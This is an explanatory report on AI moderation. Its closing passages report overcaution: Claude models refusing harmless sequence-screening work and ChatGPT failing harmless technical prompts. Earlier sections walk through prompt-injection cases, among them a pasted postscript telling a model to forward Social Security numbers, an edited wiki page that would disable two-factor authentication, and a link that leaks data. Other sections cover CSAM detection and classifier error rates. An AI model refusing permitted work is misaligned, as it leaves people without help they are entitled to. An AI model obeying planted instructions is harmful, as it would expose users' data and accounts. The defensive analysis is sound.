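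The boundary is harder to find when a user pastes text without quotation marks. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with an email to her team about an article on productivity. The pasted text ends with a postscript containing instructions to search her email for Social Security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The model should draft the email, point out the postscript, and not act on it unless she asks again. OpenAI expects the model to do its best to infer where pasted material begins, especially if the message is long enough that the user may have missed something in it.

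OpenAI strongly advises app developers to put outside text in a block marked as untrusted where that is available, or otherwise in a structured format such as JSON, which keeps each piece of data in a labeled field. The company warns that without such marks, it can be extremely difficult for the model to tell a planted instruction from the app developer's own.

### Lending authority to a document

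People upload assignments, forms and style guides because they want the model to follow them, so a model that ignored all instructions in files would be useless for a lot of work. OpenAI therefore lets someone with authority to instruct the model delegate some of that authority to a file.

Material given to a chatbot may be allowed only a small influence on its response. In one example, the developer of a shop's chatbot forbids free shipping. The developer also includes a customer's stated preferences, which the chatbot may use to adapt its style but not the substance of what it does. The customer has asked for a thank-you at the end of every message and for any shipping discount he requests. When he asks for free shipping, the chatbot should refuse and then thank him for shopping there. Both giving him free shipping and leaving out the thank-you are violations.

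Users can also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README, a file that explains how the code works. OpenAI tells the model to follow such instructions when they are clearly intended and low-risk, and to ignore those unrelated to the task. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask the user. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. An instruction file in the project's own folder also deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

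A user can also tell a model to follow instructions from a source that has been compromised. Suppose an employee tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has edited the page to include steps to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model cannot dismiss these steps as untrusted text, because the employee authorized the page. It should notice that no sensible IT department would ask for them, and check with the employee before doing anything.

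Some attacks are not visible in the model's answer. In an example about tax credits, the user has given the model her income and Social Security number, and a web page offers instant verification at an address that contains both. If the model opened that address, it would send her details to whoever runs the site, regardless of what it then wrote in its reply.

### What the October 2026 revision changed

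The revised Spec organizes its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, worked from a comparison of the two versions and found the chain of command, which ranks instructions, "fundamentally unchanged". The ranking has been stable for longer than that, since Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* already gave untrusted text as the lowest rank in an earlier version.

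The transformation exception is less certain to have survived in the same form. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) goes through the new and retired guidance without mentioning a change to the exception. But a short summary could easily leave out a rewording, so an app developer who relies on the exception should check the current text. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on private personal information when it explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules, which could conflict with the alumni directory example.

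Prompt injection has become more prominent. In 2025, an OpenAI document mentioned malicious instructions on a website as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal. The document now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, alongside the model's own failures and harmful instructions from users or app developers.

The revision also moves the rule on controlling side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files, from the highest level to the user's level. Users can now explicitly relax the rule, but planted text still cannot, because it has no authority. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's Opus model that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. It might matter for users who get tired of confirming actions and tell an agent to stop asking, because the confirmation is often the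 last chance to catch a planted instruction that the model has mistaken for a real one.

A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context, including past conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes an example in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. A rule about untrusted instructions might not stop payment of a fraudulent invoice of this kind, because the invoice contains nothing that looks like an attack and paying invoices is the agent's job. A habit of checking unusual and costly steps would stop the payment.

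OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand what people intend. But the more a model infers from context, the more an attacker can achieve by changing that context. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI limits this risk by ruling that inferred preferences can never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. This limit does not help when the user has given no explicit instruction on the matter.

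### Anthropic's version

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. Yet the two companies treat planted text in almost the same way. The constitution, published in this version in January 2026, uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, app developers (which it calls operators) and users. Other people, other AI agents, and inputs such as documents and search results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, and then act on what its principals want.

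The companies differ more on whether a model may work on harmful material. Anthropic has a short list of things Claude must never do, which includes generating child sexual abuse material. Beyond that list, it relies mostly on Claude's judgment. Among many considerations, Claude should weigh how much its help adds to what is already freely available, which is also the reasoning behind OpenAI's transformation exception. Claude could therefore treat translating a threat differently from translating a weapons manual without a separate rule for each. The drawback is that a moderator cannot look up in advance whether Claude will process the content she has exported.

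### Why planted instructions still get through

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version, and it can accidentally teach the wrong behavior. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The last two are a particular problem for defending against prompt injection, because an attacker can search for a situation that the training missed.

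The company has released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a small number of examples. It reports broad improvement across its models over time. Such tests can show whether a model has learned the rule about untrusted text, but they are a poor measure of how well it resists someone who keeps rewriting the attack. If a model follows a planted instruction once in 100 attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

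A separate detector can reduce that chance. If it caught nine out of ten of the attacks that fooled the model, the attacker's chance over 100 attempts would fall to about 10%. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, which is optimistic, because the invoice with new bank details might fool both. A detector will also produce false positives, because harmless texts such as recipes, school worksheets and articles about prompt injection also contain instructions.

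Another option is to check what the model is about to do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), about the company's always-on personal agents, lists "a separate check before dots act" among the safeguards. Checking the action has an advantage over checking the text, because a hidden request to forward Social Security numbers, however it is worded, still requires sending an email that contains them.

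### The export as the model reads it

The transformation exception is meant for work like summarizing and sorting the 20 abusive posts. The volunteer uploaded the text herself and wants nothing added to it. The model should not refuse because the posts are unpleasant, or soften them so much that she cannot tell an insult from a threat.

Some posts would need more care. If a post gives another mother's home address and urges members to visit her, the model may include the address in the volunteer's table, because it is in the export, but it should not search for a missing house number. If a father explains how to read his ex-wife's private messages but leaves out a step, the model may label and summarize his post. It may not supply the step, even if the volunteer says she needs to know whether the method works, because a good cause does not change the exception. If a post only links to abusive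 material, the model may not fetch that material and reproduce it. If a post sexualizes a child, the model may not repeat it in any form, but it should still be able to tell the volunteer in neutral terms which post needs her attention.

The line telling AI systems to leave out the post's author has no authority if it arrives in an attached file. But the small business that built the app may have pasted all 200 posts into the message below the volunteer's request, so that the line reaches the model as if she had typed it. The model should still infer that a sentence in the middle of a post about sleep training is not an instruction from the volunteer. The app developer could have made this clearer by sending the posts as JSON, with separate fields for the author, date and text.

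Either way, the summary should include the author and preferably mention the line as well. She may have an innocent reason for it, such as having written about her son's illness and not wanting software to process it. OpenAI's rule gives her request no more weight than a troll's, which seems harsh, but the model can't reliably tell the two apart. The volunteer may know both people, so it makes sense to show her the request and let her decide.

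She could also tell the model in advance to respect any privacy requests it finds in the posts. That would give the posts some authority over the model, and the member who wrote the worst abuse could get it left out of the summary by adding a one-sentence request. A narrower instruction would be safer, such as one to replace the names of people who ask for privacy but keep their posts in the summary.

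As long as the app just writes summaries, the only harm from obeying the planted line is that the volunteer's summary leaves out one author. If the small business later lets the model hide posts and suspend members, a similar line could get an innocent parent suspended. Before adding that feature, the business should make the app show the volunteer each proposed suspension, with the post that prompted it, and wait for her approval.

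## Detecting and reporting child sexual abuse images

The law forbids people to possess or send child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so it can be a crime for an app developer to keep a suspect image, show it to a colleague or test classifiers on it, as they could with a violent picture. Developers also can't set a classifier's threshold in the usual way, by collecting a few hundred examples and seeing how it scores them. Companies depend on tools from the few organizations that can lawfully handle the material. The main one in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, the national hub for reports of suspected exploitation.

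Much of the material is also old. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes images of one child that have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files NCMEC receives. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, only 48% were unique. Software is much more reliable at recognizing an image that people have already identified than at judging a new one.

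### Matching known images

An ordinary file fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Real systems are more elaborate, but a toy version works like this:

1. Shrink the image to a gray grid of 4 by 4 squares, so that each of the 16 squares has one brightness value.
2. Write 1 for every square that is brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. These 16 bits are the fingerprint.
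3. Compare the fingerprint with each one on a list of known images, and count the positions where the two differ.
4. Accept a match if the count is within a set distance, in this case 2.

| Image | Fingerprint | Bits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known image on the list | 1110 1100 1000 0001 | – | – |
| Resized copy | 1110 1100 1000 0011 | 1 | Match |
| New image | 0110 0101 1010 1100 | 7 | No match |

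Resizing has little effect because the method shrinks every copy to the same 16 squares. At most, a square close to average brightness may move to the other side of the average, as one did here. Cropping or mirroring has a larger effect because it moves parts of the picture into different squares.

The method can match a new image only by coincidence, because the image's fingerprint is not on the list. It compares patterns of light and dark without assessing what the picture shows, so a new photograph of abuse is no more likely to match than a photograph of a bicycle.

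Accidental matches would be common in the toy version. A 16-bit fingerprint has only 65,536 possible values, and 137 of them lie within 2 bits of any given one, so a list of a few thousand known images would match almost any unrelated photo. Meta's PDQ, a widely used method, produces 256 bits, which makes accidental matches far rarer, though they become more common if a company allows too large a distance.

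A loose detection threshold can produce mostly false positives, as Amazon's experience shows. In 2025 the company scanned public web data for known CSAM before training AI models on the data, and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said that Amazon had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) disclosed that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of the reports. It retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

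Those reports were about web pages, so they did not implicate any customers. A chatbot company with the same error rate on uploads would report about 250 harmless images for each abusive one, and every report could name a user. Amazon has human reviewers verify the matches in its photo storage service.

Matching also depends on the list of fingerprints that files are compared with. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its fingerprint to their list. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to file reports, so most of them don't use NCMEC's list, although some may use another.

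### Classifiers for new images

To find images that nobody has reported, companies use classifiers trained to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. *CSAM Detection*, a service from the moderation software company Hive, runs hash matching first and uses its classifier only if there is no match. The classifier, which Hive offers with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features. Hive then deletes the original and classifies the embedding, so that it does not store any CSAM.

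The app receives three scores that add up to 1: one for CSAM, one for pornography that does not involve children, and one for everything else. Scores of 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02 would suggest that the picture is almost certainly sexual but the person's age is in doubt. Google's classifier gives only a priority for human review, and ROOST's *Google Content Safety API* explains that organizations that use the classifier must review the content themselves before acting.

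Human reviewers are needed because hard cases depend on facts that a score cannot settle, such as whether someone is 17 or 19. Google's *Better prioritization* points reviewers to guidelines on assessing puberty from clinical evidence and on distinguishing medical images from others. Reviewers can still make mistakes, but they can also use the rest of the conversation as evidence. For example, a parent may have uploaded a photo of a toddler's rash and asked whether to see a doctor.

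OpenAI released its own image classifier on November 16, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct. Reviewers would see far fewer harmless family photos, but the comparison does not measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

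Results from early partners also support human review. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These rates measure different things, but both suggest that reporting every flag automatically would lead to many mistaken reports.

The classifier also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. Investigators need to know this because a real photograph may show a child who is still in danger. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, while the companies that sent the reports had marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated.

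### OpenAI's guidance for app developers

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises app developers to consider hash matching for known images and a separate classifier for new ones. For hash matching, developers need software that computes image fingerprints, such as PDQ or Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and a list of known images' fingerprints to compare them with. Some suppliers provide only one of these. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers small businesses a matching service that takes little technical expertise to set up.

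Only approved organizations may use the new image classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free review tool, Coop, does both. The general moderation model is not a substitute for the classifier, because OpenAI tells app developers not to send it suspected CSAM. The classifier does not work in the combined request, so an app that relies on that method has to screen pictures beforehand in a separate request.

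Hash matching detects only known images, so an app developer who has it but no classifier has no automatic way to flag a new abuse image and may send one to the general model in good faith. Developers who accept image uploads should therefore apply for access to a classifier before launch.

OpenAI also asks app developers to associate every upload with a user and to send a stable identifier with each request. The identifier should be a unique string, such as a hashed email address, that does not reveal who the person is. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can give the app developer the identifier so the developer can find the account. Using identifiers also makes it less likely that one user's uploads will disrupt access for the whole business.

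Finally, the app developer should write a response plan that sets out who reviews reports, how urgent cases reach the police, what happens to the accounts involved and who can make those decisions. In a business with four employees, the plan might name one trained person to look at flagged images so that the other three don't have to. OpenAI describes its recommendations as a starting point, not as legal advice or a universal standard of care.

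### The duty to report

American law requires companies to report CSAM, but PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* notes that they do not have to monitor or search all user content. Under section 2258A of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of an apparent offense. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense and $1 million for a repeat offense. For smaller companies, the maximum fines are $600,000 and $850,000.

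A company that never scans uploads therefore does not violate this section, and will have little to report. A company that does scan has to decide when a flag counts as actual knowledge. Once a reviewer confirms that an image is CSAM, the company clearly has actual knowledge. It is less clear whether a classifier score of 0.6 on an image nobody has looked at is enough.

When an app runs on another company's model, the duty to report falls on whichever provider knows about the material, which may be both. Suppose the image in the forum volunteer's export is CSAM. If the app developer's own check finds a match and a reviewer confirms it, the developer has to file the report, and the image need never reach the model provider. If the app has no such check and OpenAI detects the image, OpenAI has to report it. The app developer would also have to report once it learned the facts, perhaps from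 OpenAI's notice, since the duty as worded has no exception for cases another company has already reported.

The law defines providers as electronic communication services and remote computing services. An app that stores uploads or carries messages probably qualifies, and OpenAI advises app developers to register with NCMEC or their local hotline. The forum that hosts the original post may also have a duty to report. The volunteer doesn't have to report the image, but she can. Members of the public made about 170,000 reports in 2025.

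A second report can be useful because the two companies hold different information. OpenAI may have only the image and an anonymous string, while the app developer has the email address and possibly the IP address. In 2025, more than 10% of reports from technology companies contained too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offense occurred. More than half of the reports from xAI, Amazon AI Services and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, had this problem. NCMEC says xAI and Amazon improved considerably in early 2026.

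App developers also cannot assume that a model provider scans their users' images. Anthropic says it uses hash matching and classifiers on its "first-party services", the products it offers to users directly.

### What the report counts can show

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, the company's latest count. Anthropic filed 15,079 in the same period. Both figures are much higher than a year earlier, although Anthropic has changed the unit it counts.

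| Company | Period | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 reports, 74,559 pieces of content |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 reports, 126,226 pieces of content |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 613 pieces of content |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 reports |
| Amazon, all services | 2025 | 26,500 reports, after retractions |

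OpenAI's reports rose by 69% in a year, but the number of reports does not measure how many people abused its products. The company may file several reports about one user or file, and it counts later additions to serious cases as separate reports. People also send ChatGPT more pictures than before, so the count would rise even if the abusive share of uploads stayed the same. WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* adds that reports can also rise when a platform changes its automated moderation or its criteria for reporting.

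Better detection explains part of the increase in Anthropic's reports. The company described only hash matching in early 2025 and added classifiers later that year. But the classifier for new images accounted for only 2,018 of the reports in the first half of 2026, while hash matches accounted for 12,614. Most of the increase must therefore have another cause, such as more uploads, wider scanning or longer lists of known images. The counts do not include the number of confirmed images per million scanned, which would help to separate these causes.

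A change in the law can have the same effect. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes largely to the new duty under the REPORT Act.

NCMEC's totals for AI-related reports are even harder to interpret. The center counted 4,700 in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. It first put the 2025 figure at 1.5 million, and noted that 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon and contained no actionable information. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives a figure of more than 400,000. The center does not explain the revision, but the difference is close to the number of reports that Amazon retracted.

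Part of the problem is that the label "AI-related" also covers files found in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the nearly half a million AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. By Amazon's account, none of them concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had found the files in training data.

The revised total includes more than 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate CSAM, and more than 145,000 of users who used AI on an abusive file without a text prompt. Only about 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Most of the reports that NCMEC could classify therefore involved a file that a user had supplied, which hash matching and image classifiers can help detect. But another 200,000 reports, about half the total, contained too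 little information to show how anyone had used AI.

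## Why filtering goes wrong at scale

Amazon retracted 99.6% of its reports after deliberately setting a loose threshold. Even a far more accurate check can be wrong about most of what it flags if harmful content is rare enough.

### Rare harm and many flags

Suppose a chatbot service handles 1 billion messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. (These figures and the error rates below are illustrative.) A classifier with 95% recall catches 95,000 of the 100,000 harmful messages and misses 5,000. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags 0.5% of the harmless messages, or about 5 million a day. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is therefore only about 1.9%.

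If p is the harmful share of all messages, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When harm is this rare, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision. For half of its flags to be right, the classifier could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

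A second check on the flagged messages, as in the two-stage systems described earlier, helps much more:

| Check | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 95% recall, 0.5% false positive rate | 95,000 | About 5 million | 1.9% |
| Second: 95% recall, 2% false positive rate | 90,250 | About 100,000 | 47% |

The second check misses another 4,750 harmful messages, so the pair misses nearly twice as many as the first check alone. The 47% also assumes that the second check flags only 2% of the harmless messages that the first check wrongly flagged. The rate may be higher, because the same jokes and quotations may trigger both checks. At 20%, precision would fall to about 8%.

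Published figures for real traffic are similar. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the accuracy assumed above, a single check for suicidal thoughts would have a precision of about 8.7%. At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, it would flag about 13 million harmless messages daily. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

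Rarity also makes it hard to measure how much harm there is. The classifier in the illustration flags 0.51% of messages, about 50 times the true rate, so counting flags would greatly overestimate the harm.

The effect is hard to see in most benchmarks because they contain far more harmful content than real traffic does. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested how well small general-purpose models judge online comments one at a time. In one dataset, where 11% of comments were toxic, Llama 3 had a recall of 98% and a precision of 28%. The researchers then removed harmless comments until the two kinds were equally common. Recall stayed at 98%, and precision rose to 76% only because there were fewer harmless comments to flag by mistake.

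Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of only 0.05% for Anthropic's weapons classifiers, or five exchanges in 10,000, but many of those flags could still be false. If one exchange in 10,000 really sought help with such weapons, which is probably much too high an estimate, at least four in five flags would be false.

### Long files

Checking a long file piece by piece, rather than all at once, gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If an export contains 200 harmless posts and the false positive rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. An app that blocks any file containing a flag would block most clean exports of this size. If the app only labeled the flagged posts, the volunteer would have one extra post to read, on average.

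The 63% figure depends on errors being independent, which they often aren't. If the parents on one forum share a joke that the classifier wrongly flags, that forum may get a dozen false flags while several others get none. The average would still be one false flag per export, but fewer volunteers would be affected, and those few would have much more trouble.

Splitting a file also removes context. "I'll be outside your house at eight" may be a threat or an offer of a lift, depending on the post above it. Harm can be spread over several posts, for example when one gives a woman's street, another her house number and a third the evenings when she is alone. Overlapping the pieces keeps neighboring posts together, but not distant ones such as the third and the 190th. If each piece overlaps the next by half, the classifier also has to process about twice as much text.

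Reading the whole file keeps the context, but guard models then miss much more harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models in 15 configurations. Recall fell by 50 percentage points on average, while accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed.

| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
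|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

Guard models learn almost entirely from short texts, so a long file is unlike their training data. Chen and colleagues tested whether length itself was the problem by surrounding a harmful passage with either harmless text or copies of the passage. As the text grew longer, average recall fell from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, but only from 85% to 68% with copies. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as the harmless text took up more of the models' attention and the signal from the harmful passage became too weak to change the verdict.

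If the 200 forum posts average 120 words, the export has 24,000 words, and a 100-word threat makes up about 0.4% of it. The guard models caught the harmful passage 32% of the time when it was less than 0.5% of a request, compared with 74% when it was at least half of the request. Real threads may be somewhat easier or harder than these artificial ones, because a threat on a forum is usually related to the posts around it.

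Reading texts together does reduce false alarms. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave the models numbered lists of sentences, totaling 600 to 6,000 tokens, the models missed a larger share of the harmful ones as the lists grew, but they also flagged fewer harmless ones. Llama 3 did slightly better overall on lists in which 5% to 10% of the sentences were hateful or offensive than on single sentences. The researchers had mixed the sentences at random, so the improvement cannot have come from following a conversation. They suggest that a list helps a model judge how many sentences are harmful but doesn't help it much to decide which ones.

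Even irrelevant context can change a guard model's verdict. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an app fetches documents to help a model answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models and found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document changed some of their judgments. Two apps could therefore get different verdicts on the same post because one sends more surrounding text.

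The app can still check each post in the forum export separately. Chen and colleagues found that splitting long texts improved the average performance of six guard models by 22%. But the app should then recheck flagged posts together with their neighbors, which would catch some of the first check's false positives, including the offer of a lift. Rechecking would not help with an address spread over three posts, because the first check would flag none of them.

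### Languages and dialects

An overall error rate can conceal large differences between languages. If 90% of messages are in English, a classifier could flag 0.3% of harmless English messages and 2.3% of harmless messages in other languages and still have an overall rate of 0.5%. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), which concerns text classification in general, recommends setting a separate threshold for each language and never using pooled data to set it. Separate thresholds require software that identifies the language first, and that software is less reliable for languages with little training text.

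*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on policies for African languages. Every model family did best on the English version of the test, where gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97.3%. The paper calls these English results a "deceptive ceiling" because the models do worse in languages with less training data. An app developer whose users write in Hausa or Amharic should therefore not rely on the scores in a guard model's announcement.

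The available tests don't cover many languages well. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), one large benchmark has 75,000 prompts but covers only five widely used European languages. Another covers 12 languages, but native speakers wrote only a fraction of its prompts from scratch. The paper also proposes that some failures are specific to one prompt in one language, and not just a result of the model's general weakness in that language. If so, a model with a good average score could still miss a common local threat.

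*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, reports an F1 of about 86% on two multilingual tests, one of its own and one from outside. Both consist of translated English safety data. Translation makes it easier to compare languages, but it leaves out insults that have no English equivalent. Translators also normally write the standard form of a language, so a guard model could do well on a German test without ever judging a sentence in a dialect such as Bavarian.

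### Quoted abuse and long conversations

People often repeat abusive words to report, study or argue against them. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers explore the use of LLMs for content moderation* describes research by Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, on whether language models can distinguish saying something from talking about it. The distinction matters for platforms that ban certain views but allow people to argue against them, since those arguments usually mention the banned view. A classifier that can't make this distinction will flag some people who are responding to abuse.

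Swear words cause similar mistakes. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod flagged few harmless messages, and most of those came from one test set. Nearly 73% of the false positives in that set contained profanity. The paper suggests that AutoMod may rely too much on swearing as a sign of hate, but the test set contains a lot of swearing anyway, so the 73% figure is only suggestive.

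General-purpose models can also mistake the moderator's request for misuse. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, left some models out of its main comparison because they refused so often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a different model from gpt-oss-safeguard, failed on more than 90% of items, usually by returning nothing. If the forum volunteer's app treated an empty answer as "no violation", it would let through almost every post.

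In other cases, the context is in earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. The model may point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but respond less safely many messages later. A classifier that scores only the latest message would have a similar problem, because it could treat "How high is the bridge?" as an ordinary question even if the user had spent the past hour saying goodbye.

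OpenAI now uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can take into account in later conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in internal tests on difficult cases, safe responses within long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, they improved with GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting levels, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

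The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations, so at least some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT unduly cautious in a later conversation about something else. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the summaries for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats.

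### When the labelers disagree

Researchers measure a classifier's errors against human judgments, but people often disagree about hard cases. When psychiatrists and psychologists assessed ChatGPT's responses to mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people answering at random would agree half the time. A classifier trained on such judgments will learn some of the experts' disagreements, and no retraining can make it match every expert.

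When harmful messages are rare, even a low rate of labeling mistakes can distort estimates of how many a classifier misses. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of a million messages, 100 of which are harmful. If they wrongly mark one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful, they will add about 1,000 false examples to the 100 real ones. Judged against these labels, a perfect classifier would appear to miss more than 90% of the harmful messages.

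The Twitch audit shows how the choice of labels changes a result. One of its test sets included scores for how far people agreed that each statement was offensive. When the auditors lowered the score needed to count a statement as hateful, AutoMod's recall fell because the test now included subtler examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an English benchmark labels many benign prompts as harmful, which makes a guard model seem to miss more than it does. Its examples are prompts that HaloGuard's own rules classify as safe. Correcting these labels can remove real mistakes, but it also makes the benchmark more like the policy that HaloGuard was built to follow.

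### Wrongful blocking

The most detailed study of how users experience these errors comes from the University of Chicago. Gao and colleagues, whose comparison of 14 products' rules appears earlier, also studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. A keyword search in October 2024 found 5,185 posts, of which 1,123 concerned moderation of creative work such as fiction and art. The researchers analyzed a random sample of 130 posts and their 3,839 comments, with at least two people coding each one.

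Users reported that all six products blocked plainly malicious requests, such as those for pornography or scams. They also reported several kinds of failure:

| Failure | Products with reports |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the context of the task | 6 of 6 |
| Blocking harmless requests | 5 of 6 |
| Treating similar requests differently | 5 of 6 |
| Explaining decisions poorly | 5 of 6 |
| Publishing unclear rules | 3 of 6 |
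| Handling appeals badly | 3 of 6 |

One user who wanted a portrait could not ask for a "headshot". Another found that Copilot refused to draw Batman and Catwoman getting married but accepted the same request for Nightwing and Starfire. Some people who asked the chatbot why it had blocked them got an invented reason, because the model often has no information about why a separate filter blocked the request. One person received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the image generator.

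These counts show how widespread the complaints were across products, but not how often each product makes mistakes. People are more likely to post about a blocked picture than about one they received, and the sample covers older products and only creative tasks. Reddit posts are also one-sided, because someone harmed by an image a filter missed may never learn which chatbot made it. The study is strongest on the effects of a false positive, which include lost time and ideas people no longer try.

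More recent tests suggest that wrongful refusals remain common in technical subjects. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, of which 100 were harmless and 100 were stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Screening is a safety task, so these refusals blocked work intended to prevent misuse. Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and Opus 4.8 refused 71, although these were the sequences a screener most needed them to assess.

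*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed more than half of a set of harmless technical prompts, including one about the strength of steel. Each prompt needed numbers in the answer, and the researchers interpreted a score of zero as too much moderation. A vague answer can have other causes, but ChatGPT's accompanying images were often correct while its text left out the details, so the researchers suspected that something had removed them after the model wrote its answer.

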